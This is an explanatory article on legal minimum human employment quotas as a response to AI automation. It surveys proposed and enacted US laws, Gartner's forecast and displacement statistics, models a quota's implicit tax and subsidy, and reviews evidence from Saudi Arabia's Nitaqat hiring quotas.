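# Human employment quotas as a response to AI automation

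## What a human employment quota is and who has proposed one

A human employment quota is a legal minimum share or number of human workers that a government requires employers to have, to stop AI or other machines from replacing them. The minimum applies no matter how cheap or effective the software becomes. No country has an economy-wide quota of this kind. Governments have long told firms whom to hire for other reasons, however, and the closest precedent is the nationality quota, a legal minimum share of citizens in a firm's workforce. The most detailed evidence on how firms respond comes from Nitaqat, the nationality quota system that Saudi Arabia began in 2011.

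Human employment quotas are a response to displacement, the loss of paid human work to AI or machines. The idea is new, and its advocates have mostly described it in a sentence or a paragraph without setting out a design, so much depends on which kind of quota they mean.

### Four forms

The simplest quota to state is a minimum share of human staff. In *Exponential Shift*, McNamara and Marpu (2025) suggest that the law require 30% human staff in automated sectors. Such a rule is hard to apply because software is not staff, so a company with ten employees and ten thousand AI agents has an entirely human payroll. For the share to make sense, the law would have to define a unit of work as an amount of output that either a person or an AI system can produce, so that both can be counted in the same total.

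A floor on headcount avoids that problem by counting only people and comparing the count with an earlier year. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, records that the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble announced in November 2026 that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. A hypothetical floor at 90% of the 2026 headcount would let the company cut 10% of those jobs but no more. No such floor exists, and it would not restrict a rival that started in 2027 with almost no employees, because the rival would have no earlier headcount to compare with.

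Many places already have staffing rules, which require a set number of people per machine, vehicle, shop or patient. *A people-first vision for the future of work* (Friedler, Booth and colleagues, 2026) points out that US law requires minimum staffing in air traffic control and nuclear power plants, and that many states cap the number of children per teacher in child care and the first years of school. Under such rules, the number of jobs depends on the amount of service provided, so more pupils require more teachers. A requirement that driverless trucks carry a person would be another staffing rule.

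A reservation instead allows only people to do a given task, or requires a given product to be made by hand. It protects a kind of work, and only indirectly the number of people who earn a living from it. *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age?* (Khan, 2026) describes an Illinois nursing bill, SB 3702, that lists what AI may not do, including nursing assessments, care plans, triage and decisions to admit or discharge a patient. California enacted a looser reservation in September 2026. According to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), lawyers may not fully hand over core legal work, such as drafting briefs, to AI. Since they may still hand over part of it, one lawyer with good software may do the work that used to occupy several.

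### Measures that look like quotas

California's Senate Bill 947, which its legislative sponsor called the No Robo Bosses Act, is the law most easily mistaken for a quota. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) explains that employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker, and that if they rely primarily on one, a person must corroborate the decision with relevant supporting information. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) adds that employers who rely on such systems must notify workers and give them access to data, and that the duties begin on 1 July 2027.

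SB 947 is a human review rule. It requires a person to check an automated decision but sets no minimum number of jobs, and one manager can do the checking for a workforce of any size. The act also doesn't cover the earlier decision to give a worker's tasks to software. A company could automate a whole department and still comply by having a person decide on every dismissal with the evidence in hand.

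Human review rules vary in strength, and Khan sorts the American ones by how much they require of the person involved. Virginia's 2025 law on criminal justice decisions requires only some "human involvement", and Khan warns that under the weakest laws a cursory look can become a way to avoid real review. Stronger bills give the worker power to override the machine. SB 947 is among the bills that require the reviewer to gather independent evidence. Only bills that name functions AI may not take over, like the Illinois nursing bill, count as reservations.

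Notice and disclosure laws require even less of employers. Newsom signed one such law, Senate Bill 951, on the same day. California employers must already give advance notice of mass layoffs, relocations and closures, and the new law requires them to include information about AI when automation wholly or substantially causes the displacement. The state's employment department must also publish a quarterly summary (Giella, 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*). Connecticut introduced a comparable duty in October 2026. New York's legislature went further in June, passing a bill that would require annual reports on how AI affects hiring, layoffs, hours and tasks. The bill then went to the governor, according to the National Law Review. Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley have a bill in Congress that would require companies to report AI-related layoffs to the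 Department of Labor.

Employers who fill in these forms remain as free to cut jobs as before. The forms still matter to supporters of a quota, because an inspector enforcing one would need the same information. Early results are poor. New York added a question about AI to its layoff notices in 2025, and Giella found that no notices cited AI in the following year.

Robot taxes and public job guarantees are often discussed alongside human employment quotas. A robot tax makes automation more expensive but still lets firms decide whether to automate. Under a public job guarantee, the state employs people whom firms do not hire.

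### Who has raised the idea, and how firmly

Gartner, a research and advisory firm, did much to introduce personnel managers to the phrase "human quotas". At its human-resources symposium in October 2025, it forecast that at least 30% of the world's top economies would introduce "certified human quotas" by 2032. Ania Krasniewska, a group vice president at the firm, told Business Insider that the change would be "legislation driven" and would not come from companies, according to HRreview's *Ania Krasniewska on Human Quotas*. She expected firms to have to prove compliance and cited as a possible precedent an Australian High Court ruling that employers must consider redeploying staff before they outsource or restructure.

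Gartner's prediction is a consultancy's guess about what governments will do, not a proposal or a research finding. Published accounts of it give no method, list of countries or definition. It is also unclear whether Gartner meant employment. SBAM's *Will Human Quotas be the Next Frontier in Workforce Diversity?* (2025), from an American business association, describes the quotas as a percentage of human "involvement" in automated work, and HRreview connects them with the human oversight that the European Union's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. That kind of involvement could mean one auditor monitoring a thousand automated transactions.

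Gartner does not seem to have developed the forecast much either. The ten top strategic predictions that Gartner (2025) published in the same month do not include human quotas, but that list addressed IT departments, so the omission proves little. In a November statement, Gartner (2025) said that AI would create more jobs than it eliminates and would bring "jobs chaos" rather than a jobs apocalypse.

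McNamara and Marpu also give a figure of 30%, but it is a share of staff, not of countries. It appears in a list of six strategies, alongside a four-day week and a universal basic income. They credit the proposal to unnamed "labor economists" and cite a 2021 NPR story whose headline is about Iceland's success with a shorter working week, which has no apparent connection to staffing shares. Their reference numbers are misaligned elsewhere too (the one for the EU's AI Act leads to a blog post on the future of work), so a real source may exist, but for now the 30% has no support beyond the paper itself.

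The paper also leaves open what the 30% is a share of, which matters because its estimates of the potential for automation differ widely between sectors. McNamara and Marpu put that potential at 85% in manufacturing and 25% in education. If those numbers describe shares of the work, full automation would leave people with 15% of the work in manufacturing and 75% in education. A 30% minimum would then double the human share in manufacturing and have no effect in education.

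Friedler and colleagues make a narrower and much more considered case. Writing for the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, in March 2026, they argue that people should do the jobs that consist largely of human relationships, above all teaching and care. They want laws to set minimum staffing levels in these jobs, and public money to train the extra staff. They suggest amending the Fair Labor Standards Act, the main federal law on wages and hours, and having the Labor Department's existing Wage and Hour Division enforce the minimums. Bodies made up of government, business and union representatives could then identify other occupations that need a minimum.

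They point out that schools and hospitals had too few staff long before AI arrived, so they want to raise staff numbers, not freeze them, and would let staff use AI as they saw fit. They suggest that software engineers, whose jobs AI threatens, could move into mathematics and science teaching, which has unfilled posts, but concede that pay and status would have to rise before many did. The proposal would not help insurance clerks or copywriters keep their jobs, but it would give some of them other work to move into.

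Brief searches in English, Spanish and Portuguese found no bill that would set a minimum share or number of human workers for firms in general, though they fell well short of a survey of the world's parliaments. The closest match was a Minnesota bill, HF4369, which had its first reading in March 2026. According to HR Dive, it would require employers to give 90 days' notice before deploying technology that could displace jobs, and then to provide a "transitional employment period" in which workers could retrain. Employers that failed to comply would lose access to state contracts and could be fined up to $10,000 per employee. The bill would work somewhat like a headcount floor for a few months, after which employers could cut the jobs.

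A bill in Brazil's Federal Senate from Senator Paulo Paim on protecting workers from automation would require employers to offer voluntary redundancy plans and pay each dismissed worker at least three times their highest monthly wage of the past year. This would make dismissal more expensive but would not set a number of workers the firm must keep.

### How much displacement there has been

Discussion of quotas is mostly about expected job losses. Hawley, for example, has cited projections of 10% to 20% unemployment within five years. The US unemployment rate was 4.1% in October 2026, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026).

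The most quoted measure of actual job losses comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs and tallies the cuts that US employers announce. Blumenfeld gives a total of 692,510 cuts for January to November 2026, down 41% from the same months of 2025. Giella reports that employers cited AI for 142,393 of them, or 21%, up from 54,694 in the same period a year earlier. 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, puts the total attributed to AI since Challenger began tracking it in 2023 at 214,218.

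Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) notes that the count reflects the reasons employers give and is not an independent measure of what drove each cut. Employers have motives to overstate or understate AI's role. A reorganisation around AI sounds better to investors than weak sales, yet no employer has mentioned AI on an official form in New York. The count also varies widely over time. AI accounted for 112,713 announced cuts by the end of July, fewer than 9,000 over the next three months, and then 20,992 in November alone. Announced cuts are plans that, like Procter & Gamble's, may run for years. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-market data firm Lightcast, told Human Resources Director that the data do not show AI replacing workers on a large scale.

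Most academic studies appear to support Magrini. They compare employment in occupations where AI can do many of the tasks with employment in occupations where it can do few, and they usually find no clear difference. But noisy data can hide a real difference. In *How Much Labour Displacement*, Meng and Chen (2026) asked how large an employment loss these null results rule out.

They model the change in an occupation's employment as Δlog L = −q × D × u, where u is the occupation's exposure to AI, D converts exposure into a share of working time spent with AI, and q is the employment response to each unit of that time. They compare q with the time workers say AI saves them. Between late 2024 and mid-2026, employed American adults spent 4.1% to 6.3% of their working hours using generative AI and reported saving 1.4% to 2.2% of their hours. For the dates that match a well-known comparison by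 the Budget Lab, a research group, the time saved was 0.36 of the time spent with AI. If q were 0.36, all the time saved would have turned into lost employment.

Meng and Chen's re-estimate of that comparison excludes only values of q above 0.39. A second comparison gives a limit of 0.45 against a yardstick of 0.35. Both therefore leave open whether all, some or none of the reported savings became job losses. The exact limits deserve less weight than this general point, because the calculation assumes that every occupation responds alike and Meng and Chen made several choices after seeing the results. Even the worst case on their yardstick corresponds to saving about 2% of hours.

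The clearest warning signs are among young workers. Meng and Chen cite Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, who found a 19% employment gap for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations. The gap shrinks when the researchers control for education, and part of it predates generative AI. Similar relative declines appeared around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009. If AI explains some of the gap, much of the loss may come from slower hiring, which would not show up in layoff counts or notices. A headcount floor would at least capture it, because leaving a post vacant lowers the headcount just as a dismissal does.

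### What a quota might be for

People who favour a quota can want different things from it. Some want to protect workers' income, since a worker who keeps a job keeps the wage without applying to the state. Others want to give workers time to prepare for a change of job. David Gottfried, the sponsor of the Minnesota bill, defends its transitional period on the ground that workers could learn new skills before they have to move, inside the same company or elsewhere.

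A third aim is to preserve human skills, both in case a system fails and because junior jobs train future experts. Another is to protect the value that work has in itself. Friedler and colleagues write of "meaningful well-paid work" that rebuilds communities, and they value the relationship between teacher and pupil for its own sake as well as for its results. Some people will care most about political bargaining power. Workers whom an economy needs can strike, and a government that depends on taxes from their wages has reason to listen to them. A quota would preserve some of that leverage by law.

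The design of a quota depends on which of these aims it serves. A quota meant to allow time to adjust would shrink each year until it reached zero, while one meant to preserve bargaining power would not shrink.

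## How a quota acts as a hidden tax and subsidy

A minimum share of human staff changes a firm's costs much as a tax on AI and a subsidy for wages would, although no money passes through the treasury. Consider a firm that buys H units of human work at a wage w and M units of AI work at a price r, where a unit is the work a person does in an hour. The law requires H ≥ q(H + M). If q is 30%, people must do at least three of every ten units. Counting M would be hard in practice, but this example assumes that an inspector can do it.

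If AI is cheaper, the firm will hire as few people as the law allows. Economists then say that the quota binds, and they measure how strongly it binds by its shadow price, λ, which is the amount the firm would pay to have the quota lowered by one unit of human work.

An extra unit of human work costs the firm w, but it also brings some relief from the rule. It adds a full unit to H and raises the required minimum by only q, which leaves the firm with 1 − q units to spare, each worth λ. An extra unit of AI work costs r and raises the minimum by q while adding nothing to H. The prices that guide the firm's choices are therefore:

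- for people, w − λ(1 − q)
- for AI, r + λq

These are the derivatives of wH + rM − λ[H − q(H + M)] with respect to H and M. Over the whole firm, the implicit subsidy to people totals λ(1 − q)H and the implicit tax on AI totals λqM. When the quota binds, H = q(H + M), so (1 − q)H = qM. The tax on AI therefore exactly pays for the subsidy to people.

In a hypothetical industry, a unit of human work costs $40 (w), an equally good unit of AI work costs $4 (r), and the quota (q) is 30%. For a firm that uses both, the two must cost the same once the quota is taken into account, so 40 − 0.7λ = 4 + 0.3λ, and λ is $36. This is the gap between the two prices, which the firm would save if it were free to replace one more unit of human work with AI. Each human unit receives an implicit subsidy of $25.20 and each AI unit bears an implicit tax of $10.80, which brings the effective cost of both to $14.80.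 That is also the average cost per unit, since three human units and seven AI units cost $148 in total. The tax on the seven AI units adds up to $75.60, which equals the total subsidy on the three human units.

Staff still earn $40, and the firm receives no outside payment towards their wages. It can sell at $14.80 and pay $40 wages only because most of its work costs $4. Customers pay the difference between $14.80 and the $4 they could have paid without the quota, and they may well object. Before Nitaqat, Saudi Arabia tried to reserve wholesale produce, gold and jewellery, and taxis entirely for Saudi workers, in effect a 100% quota. Lopesciolo, Muhaj and Pan (2021) report in *The Quest for Increased Saudization* that these attempts tended to be short-lived because of public outcry over higher prices.

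The same algebra applies to low carbon fuel standards, which limit the average emissions per unit of energy that a producer sells. Holland, Hughes and Knittel (2009) show in *Greenhouse Gas Reductions under Low Carbon Fuel Standards?* that such a standard taxes fuels dirtier than the limit and subsidises cleaner ones. Their formula gives exactly the tax and subsidy above if AI work is treated as a fuel with emissions of 1, human work as a fuel with none, and the limit is 1 − q. They note that the analysis applies to any policy that regulates a rate when its real target is a level. A government uses such a policy when it sets a share of human work because it wants a number of jobs.

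Holland and colleagues find that a standard of this kind is generally inefficient, and that the best one a regulator can choose may be so loose that it has no effect. The problem with their fuel standard is that its subsidy encourages people to use more energy. A human employment quota instead causes problems through its tax, which funds the wage subsidy by raising the product's price and so reduces the sales on which the jobs depend. A government that wants people in work could subsidise their wages directly. The tax may still appeal to those who think firms automate too much. Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, model firms that ignore how their layoffs reduce spending at other firms, and conclude that only a tax on automation corrects the excess automation that results.

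A headcount floor, by contrast, does not depend on M. The effective price of human work becomes w − λ and that of AI work stays at r, so a growing firm can add AI work at $4 a unit without having to hire more people. The nearest equivalent in the fuel study is a standard that measures emissions against past energy production. In simulations of the US market, it achieved the same cut in emissions as the ordinary standard for $60 to $868 a tonne, compared with $307 to $2,272. But because a headcount floor does not tax AI to fund the subsidy, the $36 for each unit of human work has to come out of profits, which are small in a competitive market.

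### How customers respond to the price

A 30% quota need not preserve 30% of the old jobs. If people once did all the work, the price has fallen from $40 to $14.80, so customers will buy more. The price elasticity of demand, ε, measures how much more. When ε is 1, a 1% price cut raises sales by about 1%.

If competition makes firms sell at average cost and ε is the same at every price, sales reach (40/14.8)^ε times their old level. People do three-tenths of the work, so human work is 0.3 × (40/14.8)^ε times its old level. The table gives both as percentages of their levels in the all-human industry.

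| Elasticity of demand | Sales, 30% quota, AI at $4 | Human work, 30% quota, AI at $4 | Human work, 30% quota, AI almost free | Human work, 50% quota, AI at $4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 164% | 49% | 55% | 67% |
| 1 | 270% | 81% | 100% | 91% |
| 1.5 | 444% | 133% | 183% | 123% |

In the middle row, the elasticity is 1, so customers spend the same total amount whatever the price. Wages used to make up all of that spending and now make up $12 of every $14.80, or 81%, so 81% of the human work remains. For all of it to return, the elasticity would have to be about 1.21.

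Without the quota, though, these firms would employ nobody, since AI would do all the work at a tenth of the cost. Keeping even 49% of the original jobs is a large gain by comparison, but the quota reduces output. At an elasticity of 1, an unregulated industry would sell ten times the old volume, compared with 2.7 times under the quota.

Under a binding quota, cheaper AI adds jobs, whereas it normally threatens them. Average cost is 12 + 0.7r, so a fall in the AI cost r lowers the product's price, raises sales and obliges firms to hire more people. The effect is limited because the price cannot drop below the $12 of wages in each unit. As r approaches zero, human work approaches q^(1 − ε) of its old level. Most of the possible price cut has happened by the time AI costs $4, and a further fall to zero lowers the price by only another $2.80.

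A stricter quota can even reduce human work. A 50% quota raises the average cost to $22. When demand is not very elastic, the larger human share outweighs the lost sales. At an elasticity of 1.5, the lost sales outweigh the larger share, and human work falls from 133% to 123% of its old level. In that case, human work would peak at a share of about 22%. A legislature that knew the price of AI but not the elasticity could not tell whether tightening the rule would create or destroy jobs.

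*AI and Jobs* (Bessen, 2018) estimates the price elasticity of demand in three American industries over long periods. It fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995 for cotton cloth, from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982 for steel, and from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007 for cars. Bessen attributes the decline to buyers satisfying their most valuable uses first. People will pay a high price for a first set of clothes but not for curtains, so each price cut brings in new uses until few remain. During the nineteenth century, output per worker in cotton textiles rose nearly 30-fold, but Americans came to consume 100 times as much cloth, so employment in the mills grew. Later, buyers already had enough cloth, and further productivity gains reduced employment.

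In Bessen's model, technology adds jobs whenever the elasticity exceeds 1. The threshold is higher in the invented industry because the human work in each unit falls by 70% while the price falls by only 63%. His estimates also suggest that the bottom row of the table is too optimistic, because an industry that starts with an elasticity of 1.5 is unlikely to keep it as its price falls that far.

Elasticity matters just as much where there is no quota. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which firms can fill posts with AI. Unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points when the elasticity is 1.5, but by only 0.7 points at 4 and 0.3 at 8, although AI does about a third of the work in all three cases. Firms put AI into new posts when they can expand, and otherwise into posts that people already hold.

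Nobody yet knows the figure for much of the office work that AI can now do. Fortune (2026) asked whether cheaper legal memos, financial models and consulting decks will create new demand, or whether clients already had most of what they needed and will get it from fewer people.

### Less convenient firms and markets

People and AI are rarely perfect substitutes. Suppose that, at the mix the quota requires, the last unit of human work is worth m units of AI work to the firm. The shadow price is then λ = (w − mr)/(1 − q + mq). When m is 1, λ is $36, as before. If the last person does something AI does badly and is worth four AI units, λ falls to $12.63. At ten units it falls to zero, because the firm would have hired that person anyway. A person who adds nothing raises λ to $57.14. The firm then pays three idle people for every seven units of AI work, so each AI unit effectively costs $21.14.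 The tax still pays for the subsidy in all these cases. But the quota costs far more where people have least to contribute, so a single percentage for the whole economy would be very expensive in some trades and cost almost nothing in others.

Imperfect substitution also means that the wage will not stay at $40. In the economy-wide model of *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), 10% more AI raises wages by about 0.35%, even as labour's share of income falls by about 1%. More AI lowers wages in this model only when the elasticity of substitution between AI and people, a measure of how easily one replaces the other, exceeds about 3. An economy-wide quota would also raise demand for workers. Where workers are scarce, some of the hidden subsidy would go to higher pay for people who have jobs, and each extra dollar on the wage would add 30 cents to the product's average cost.

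Market power makes sales respond less to a fall in costs. A firm that is first to automate, with rivals still at $40, could keep its price just below $40. Its sales would barely change, human work would fall to 30% of its former level, and the firm would keep nearly $25.20 on every unit. In less extreme cases, customers still get part of the saving. A monopolist facing a straight-line demand curve passes on half of any fall in its costs, so its price would drop by $12.60 instead of $25.20. Holland and colleagues argue that market power leaves the hidden tax and subsidy in place but changes how output responds to them. Under a quota, market power also means that some of the cost may come out of profits.

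In the example so far, the first employee costs no more than the hundredth. But a company that runs entirely on AI has no payroll system, workplace or managers. Suppose that acquiring them would cost $20,000 a year. The average cost per unit would rise from $14.80 to $16.80 for a firm that sells 10,000 units a year, and to $34.80 for one that sells 1,000.

Miller, Peck and Seflek (2021), in *Missing Women, Integration Costs, and Big Push Policies*, studied a real cost of this sort. Saudi firms that employed both sexes had to provide separate workspaces and facilities. In January 2009, about 73% of the firms in their data employed no Saudi women, compared with about 43% if firms had hired at random for the same jobs. In their model, a firm opens its posts to women only if it expects to hire enough of them to justify the fixed cost. The condition is nθ > c/β, where n is the number of vacancies,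 θ is the chance that the best candidate for a post is a woman, c is the fixed cost, and β measures how much candidates differ in quality. Nitaqat did not distinguish between men and women, but it pushed many firms past this threshold by making them hire more Saudis.

Once a firm has paid for the new facilities, it has less reason to go back, so Miller and colleagues suggest that even a temporary push could have lasting effects, though they could not test this directly. Their suggestion applies poorly to a trade like the invented one, where a firm that had built an office and a payroll system to satisfy a quota would still save $36 on every unit of human work by letting its workers go when the quota lapsed. A lasting effect is more plausible where people are worth roughly what they cost and firms have never tried hiring them.

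Fixed costs also favour big employers. *Big Push Policies and Firm-Level Barriers to Employing Women* (2019), an earlier version of Miller, Peck and Seflek's paper, cites research on the Americans with Disabilities Act, which requires employers to accommodate disabled workers. The cost of complying shifted the employment of disabled people from small and medium firms to large ones.

Some firms will close instead. *Can Hiring Quotas Work?* (Peck, 2017) found that under Nitaqat, the increase in closures was concentrated among firms that had employed no Saudis at the start. If all firms are alike, closures are how an industry shrinks when its price rises, and the formula for human work already accounts for them. But the formula doesn't account for products that exist only because AI is cheap. A service worth $10 a unit to its customers is viable when AI produces it for $4, but not when humans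 produce it for $40 or when a quota raises the cost to $14.80. The quota would close that business without saving any jobs, because the business had no human jobs to begin with.

Competitors outside the quota do the most damage to the scheme. A foreign firm, or a domestic one too small for the law to cover, can sell for $4 what a covered firm must sell for $14.80. The $10.80 gap equals the implicit tax on a unit of AI work. If customers see no difference between the two products, covered firms lose every sale and the quota protects nobody, even if overall demand for the product is inelastic. Covered firms would lose fewer sales where customers are loyal, transport costs are high or the work must be done in person, so a quota should work better in hairdressing than in translation. Consistent with this, Lopesciolo and colleagues found that Saudi firms under strict quotas were less likely to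 export.

### Fixing the jobs and letting the cost float

The price of AI work is low, but a legislature has to choose its rule without knowing how that price will change. Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) examines when a regulator facing such uncertainty should set a quantity and when it should set a price and let firms respond. If the regulator knows everything, the choice makes no difference, because every target quantity has a price that would produce it. Under uncertainty, a fixed quantity delivers the intended amount at an unknown cost, while a fixed price limits what firms will spend on the last unit but leaves the amount unknown.

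For human employment, the quantity is the amount of work that people keep. Its cost, C, is what firms spend by using people instead of AI, and its benefit, B, is whatever society gains from having those people in work. Weitzman's measure of the advantage of prices over quantities is

Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) / 2C″²

where σ² is the variance of the marginal cost, which here comes from uncertainty about r. C″ is the rate at which the marginal cost rises as people keep more of the work. B″ is negative and shows how quickly the marginal benefit falls. Prices are better if the cost curve bends more than the benefit curve, and quantities are better if it bends less.

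When people and AI are perfect substitutes, each unit of work kept for people adds the same $36 to costs, so under a subsidy or tax, a small price change can move firms from hiring only people to hiring none. Suppose the government pays firms a wage subsidy of $37 a unit. People now cost $3 and AI costs $4, so firms hire only people. If AI then falls to $2, they hire none. Under a 30% quota, the human share would have stayed at 30% while λ rose from $36 to $38. Real firms would respond less sharply because some tasks suit people better than others. The more varied the tasks, the better a subsidy or a tax on AI performs.

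The shape of the benefits depends on what the quota is for. If the aim is to protect incomes, the thousandth job probably does about as much good as the nine-hundredth, so the benefit curve is nearly straight. Weitzman's advice in such cases is to name the benefit as a price. A government that values a unit of human work at $20 would offer $20 and accept the loss of jobs that cost more than that to keep, whereas a quota would go on keeping them at $36. (The $36 is the firm's cost. Society's is lower if the worker would otherwise be idle.)

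Other aims may have thresholds. A country might need a minimum number of practising engineers to train the next generation, or enough people in work for a strike to matter, and falling just short could lose most of the benefit. Weitzman gives the example of a rescue operation that needs a certain number of flights, where ordering the flights is safer than offering a price and hoping enough planes turn up. His formula cannot be used to determine whether employment has such thresholds or where they lie, which would take empirical evidence.

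The case for prices over quotas is usually stronger when there are many firms. Under a uniform quota, a firm whose AI costs $4 a unit and one whose AI costs $30 must keep the same share of human work, though λ is $36 at the first and $10 at the second. If the second firm kept one more unit of human work and the first kept one fewer, they would save $26 between them. Akyol and Pichler (2015), in *A tradable employment quota*, propose allowing such exchanges under hiring quotas for women. Trading has drawbacks when jobs are not interchangeable, and *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* shows that fixed quantities can then be more efficient. For example, if a hospital paid a call centre to take on its obligation, the total number of jobs would stay the same, but there would be fewer nurses.

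Weitzman's argument from many firms also assumes that their costs move separately. He notes that firms with similar technology will have closely related costs, and that if those costs moved exactly together, the firms would behave like a single producer. Firms that rent AI from the same few suppliers have related costs in this way, since a price cut would reach all of them in the same month.

Such a cut would also raise the cost of keeping a job when many people were losing theirs. Weitzman shows that when marginal costs and marginal benefits rise together, the case for fixing the quantity is stronger, because a fixed price lets firms cut back just when the benefit is greatest. This may be the best economic argument for a quota over a subsidy, at least during a rapid transition.

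Only a headcount floor fixes the number of jobs, because under a share quota that number rises and falls with sales. Under either rule the cost per job can change, and it can look misleadingly small at first. If legislators passed the 30% quota when AI work cost $30 a unit, λ would be only $10, and the product would cost $33 instead of $30. After AI fell to $4, λ would be $36, and the product would cost $14.80 instead of $4. The quota's effect on the price would have grown from 10% to 270% without a new vote. Weitzman points out that regulators have to live with their choice until they revise it. A law could limit the cost per job in advance by letting firms pay a buy-out fee for each quota place they leave unfilled, because no firm would spend more than the fee to fill a place.

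## What Saudi Arabia's hiring quotas did to firms

Over a few months in 2011, Saudi Arabia put most private-sector jobs under binding quotas, so economists could observe what firms do when the law makes them replace cheap foreign labour with more expensive Saudi labour. Foreigners held about nine in ten private-sector jobs outside the oil industry. *Labor Market Nationalization Policies and Exporting Firm Outcomes* (Cortés, Kasoolu and Pan, 2021) reports that the median Saudi employee earned 3.3 times as much as the median foreigner. In the comparison with AI, foreign workers correspond to the software and Saudi citizens to people in general.

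### The rules of 2011

For decades before Nitaqat, Saudi law set far higher quotas, with little effect. Lopesciolo and colleagues trace the quotas back to a 1969 law that required Saudis to make up at least 75% of a firm's workforce. By 2006 the government had settled on 30% for the whole private sector, but it enforced this weakly. Firms reached about a third of that quota, according to the Labour Ministry's account of Nitaqat, which Jabarti (2011) published in the newspaper Arab News.

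Nitaqat replaced the single 30% figure with 164 quotas, one for each combination of 41 industries and four sizes of firm. Firms with fewer than ten employees were exempt. The ministry set each quota near the median percentage of Saudi employees at firms of that type, so slightly less than half of them complied from the start. A medium-sized construction firm (50 to 499 employees) needed a workforce that was 6% Saudi, while an insurance firm of similar size needed 20%. Larger firms usually faced higher quotas. Clifford Chance's *Saudization Update 2011* (2011), a law firm's briefing, shows the requirement in retail and wholesale trade rising from 10% for firms with 10 to 49 employees to 25% for those with 3,000 or more.

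Nitaqat means "bands", and the program placed each covered firm in one of four bands based on the Saudi share of its workforce. For medium-sized construction firms, Red ran from 0% to 2%, Yellow from 2% to 6%, Green from 6% to 28%, and Platinum was anything higher. Green and Platinum firms had met their quota, and Red and Yellow firms faced penalties.

Peck gives the example of a construction firm with 5 Saudi employees and 95 foreigners. At 5% Saudi, it is in the Yellow band, one percentage point short of the 6% it needs. Hiring one more Saudi would raise its share only to 5.94% (6 of 101), while hiring two would raise it to 6.9%. The firm could also comply by shedding 17 foreigners, which would leave 5 Saudis in a staff of 83, or by replacing one foreigner with a Saudi, which would give it exactly 6 in 100. At the median wages, that replacement would add about 2% to its wage bill. A firm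 of the same size with no Saudis would have to replace six foreigners, which would add about 14%.

Once a firm met a 6% quota, each additional Saudi it hired allowed it to employ almost 16 more foreigners. This gave firms that wanted to grow a strong reason to hire Saudis, and also a reason to pay for paper employees, who were on the payroll but did little or no work.

The ministry averaged each firm's Saudi share over the previous 13 weeks to stop firms from hiring Saudis for a week and then letting them go. A ministry spokesman told Zawya (2012) that a new Saudi counted as a third of an employee in the first month, two-thirds in the second and a full employee in the third. If the rest of the calculation stayed the same, the construction firm's two recruits would raise its Saudi share to 5.6% in the first month and 6.2% in the second, when it would turn Green.

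Some workers counted as more or less than one employee. In the formula Peck gives, a disabled Saudi counted as four employees and a former prisoner as two, for up to four people in each group, while students and part-time workers counted as half. The construction firm could therefore have reached 8.9% by hiring one disabled Saudi. Lopesciolo and colleagues write that women at first counted double, but Peck's formula includes no such bonus. Foreigners with a Saudi spouse or mother counted as Saudis, as did citizens of other Gulf states.

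From September 2011, the ministry penalized Red and Yellow firms by refusing their applications for new work visas, with limited exceptions for Yellow firms. It also barred Red firms from opening new branches. Red firms lost the right to renew existing visas in late November, and Yellow firms lost it in late February 2012, at least for workers who had spent six years in the country. From those dates, these firms' foreign employees could also move to a Green or Platinum firm without their employer's consent, which they had previously needed. According to Peck, the ministry designed the penalties to make it prohibitively difficult for firms that remained in the Red band to stay in business.

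Officials could enforce the quotas without visiting workplaces. Every week they counted a firm's foreign workers from visa records and its Saudi workers from social insurance records, and penalties followed automatically. Researchers also used these records to study Nitaqat.

### What firms near their quota did

Peck used the ministry's weekly records from July 2011 to October 2012, which cover more than a million firms. At the start, 116,873 of these were large enough for the quotas to apply. Simply comparing firms that employed many Saudis with those that employed few would be misleading, because the firms already differed in other ways, such as their industry. Before Nitaqat, banks and oil companies employed mostly Saudis, while builders employed almost none.

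Peck's main method, a regression kink design, avoids this problem by using the shape of the rule. Firms above their quota in July 2011 had to do nothing, however far above it they were. Firms below it had to make up their shortfall, so a firm three percentage points short had to raise its Saudi share by three points. The required increase is therefore zero above the quota and rises with the shortfall below it, so a graph of the requirement has a kink at the quota.

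Other characteristics of firms, such as their size or the quality of their managers, should change gradually along the line, without bending at the quota. If a graph of hiring or closures bends there, Nitaqat is the likely cause, and the sharpness of the bend measures its effect on firms close to the quota. Firms could not easily have chosen their position in advance, because the ministry published the quotas only in June 2011. Peck checked for signs that they had and found no cluster of firms just above the quotas and no bend in firms' initial size or staffing at the quota.

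Firms just below their quota hired about 0.24 more Saudis than they otherwise would have for each Saudi they were short. Other versions of the calculation gave between 0.23 and 0.43. Peck's main estimate showed no clear matching change in the number of foreigners, so these firms seem to have complied mostly by hiring Saudis, not by dismissing foreigners. Firms far below their quota did lose foreign staff, but Peck attributes this to the visa penalties and not to a strategy for reaching the quota.

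The harm to firms also appeared at the kink. Each percentage point by which a firm fell short of its quota reduced its growth by about 12 points over the period and raised its chance of disappearing from the data by about 22 points. The direction of these effects is more reliable than their size. In other versions of the calculation, the effect on disappearance ranges from 7 to 52 points. Even an effect of 22 points can't hold for firms far below the quota, since a firm five points short would then be certain to disappear.

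Only 37,076 of the covered firms employed any Saudis at the start. When Peck looked at those firms alone, the bend in closures disappeared. Firms with no Saudis therefore seem to have suffered most of the harm. They lacked separate workspaces for women, had no Saudi staff to recommend friends, and had little experience of recruiting Saudis.

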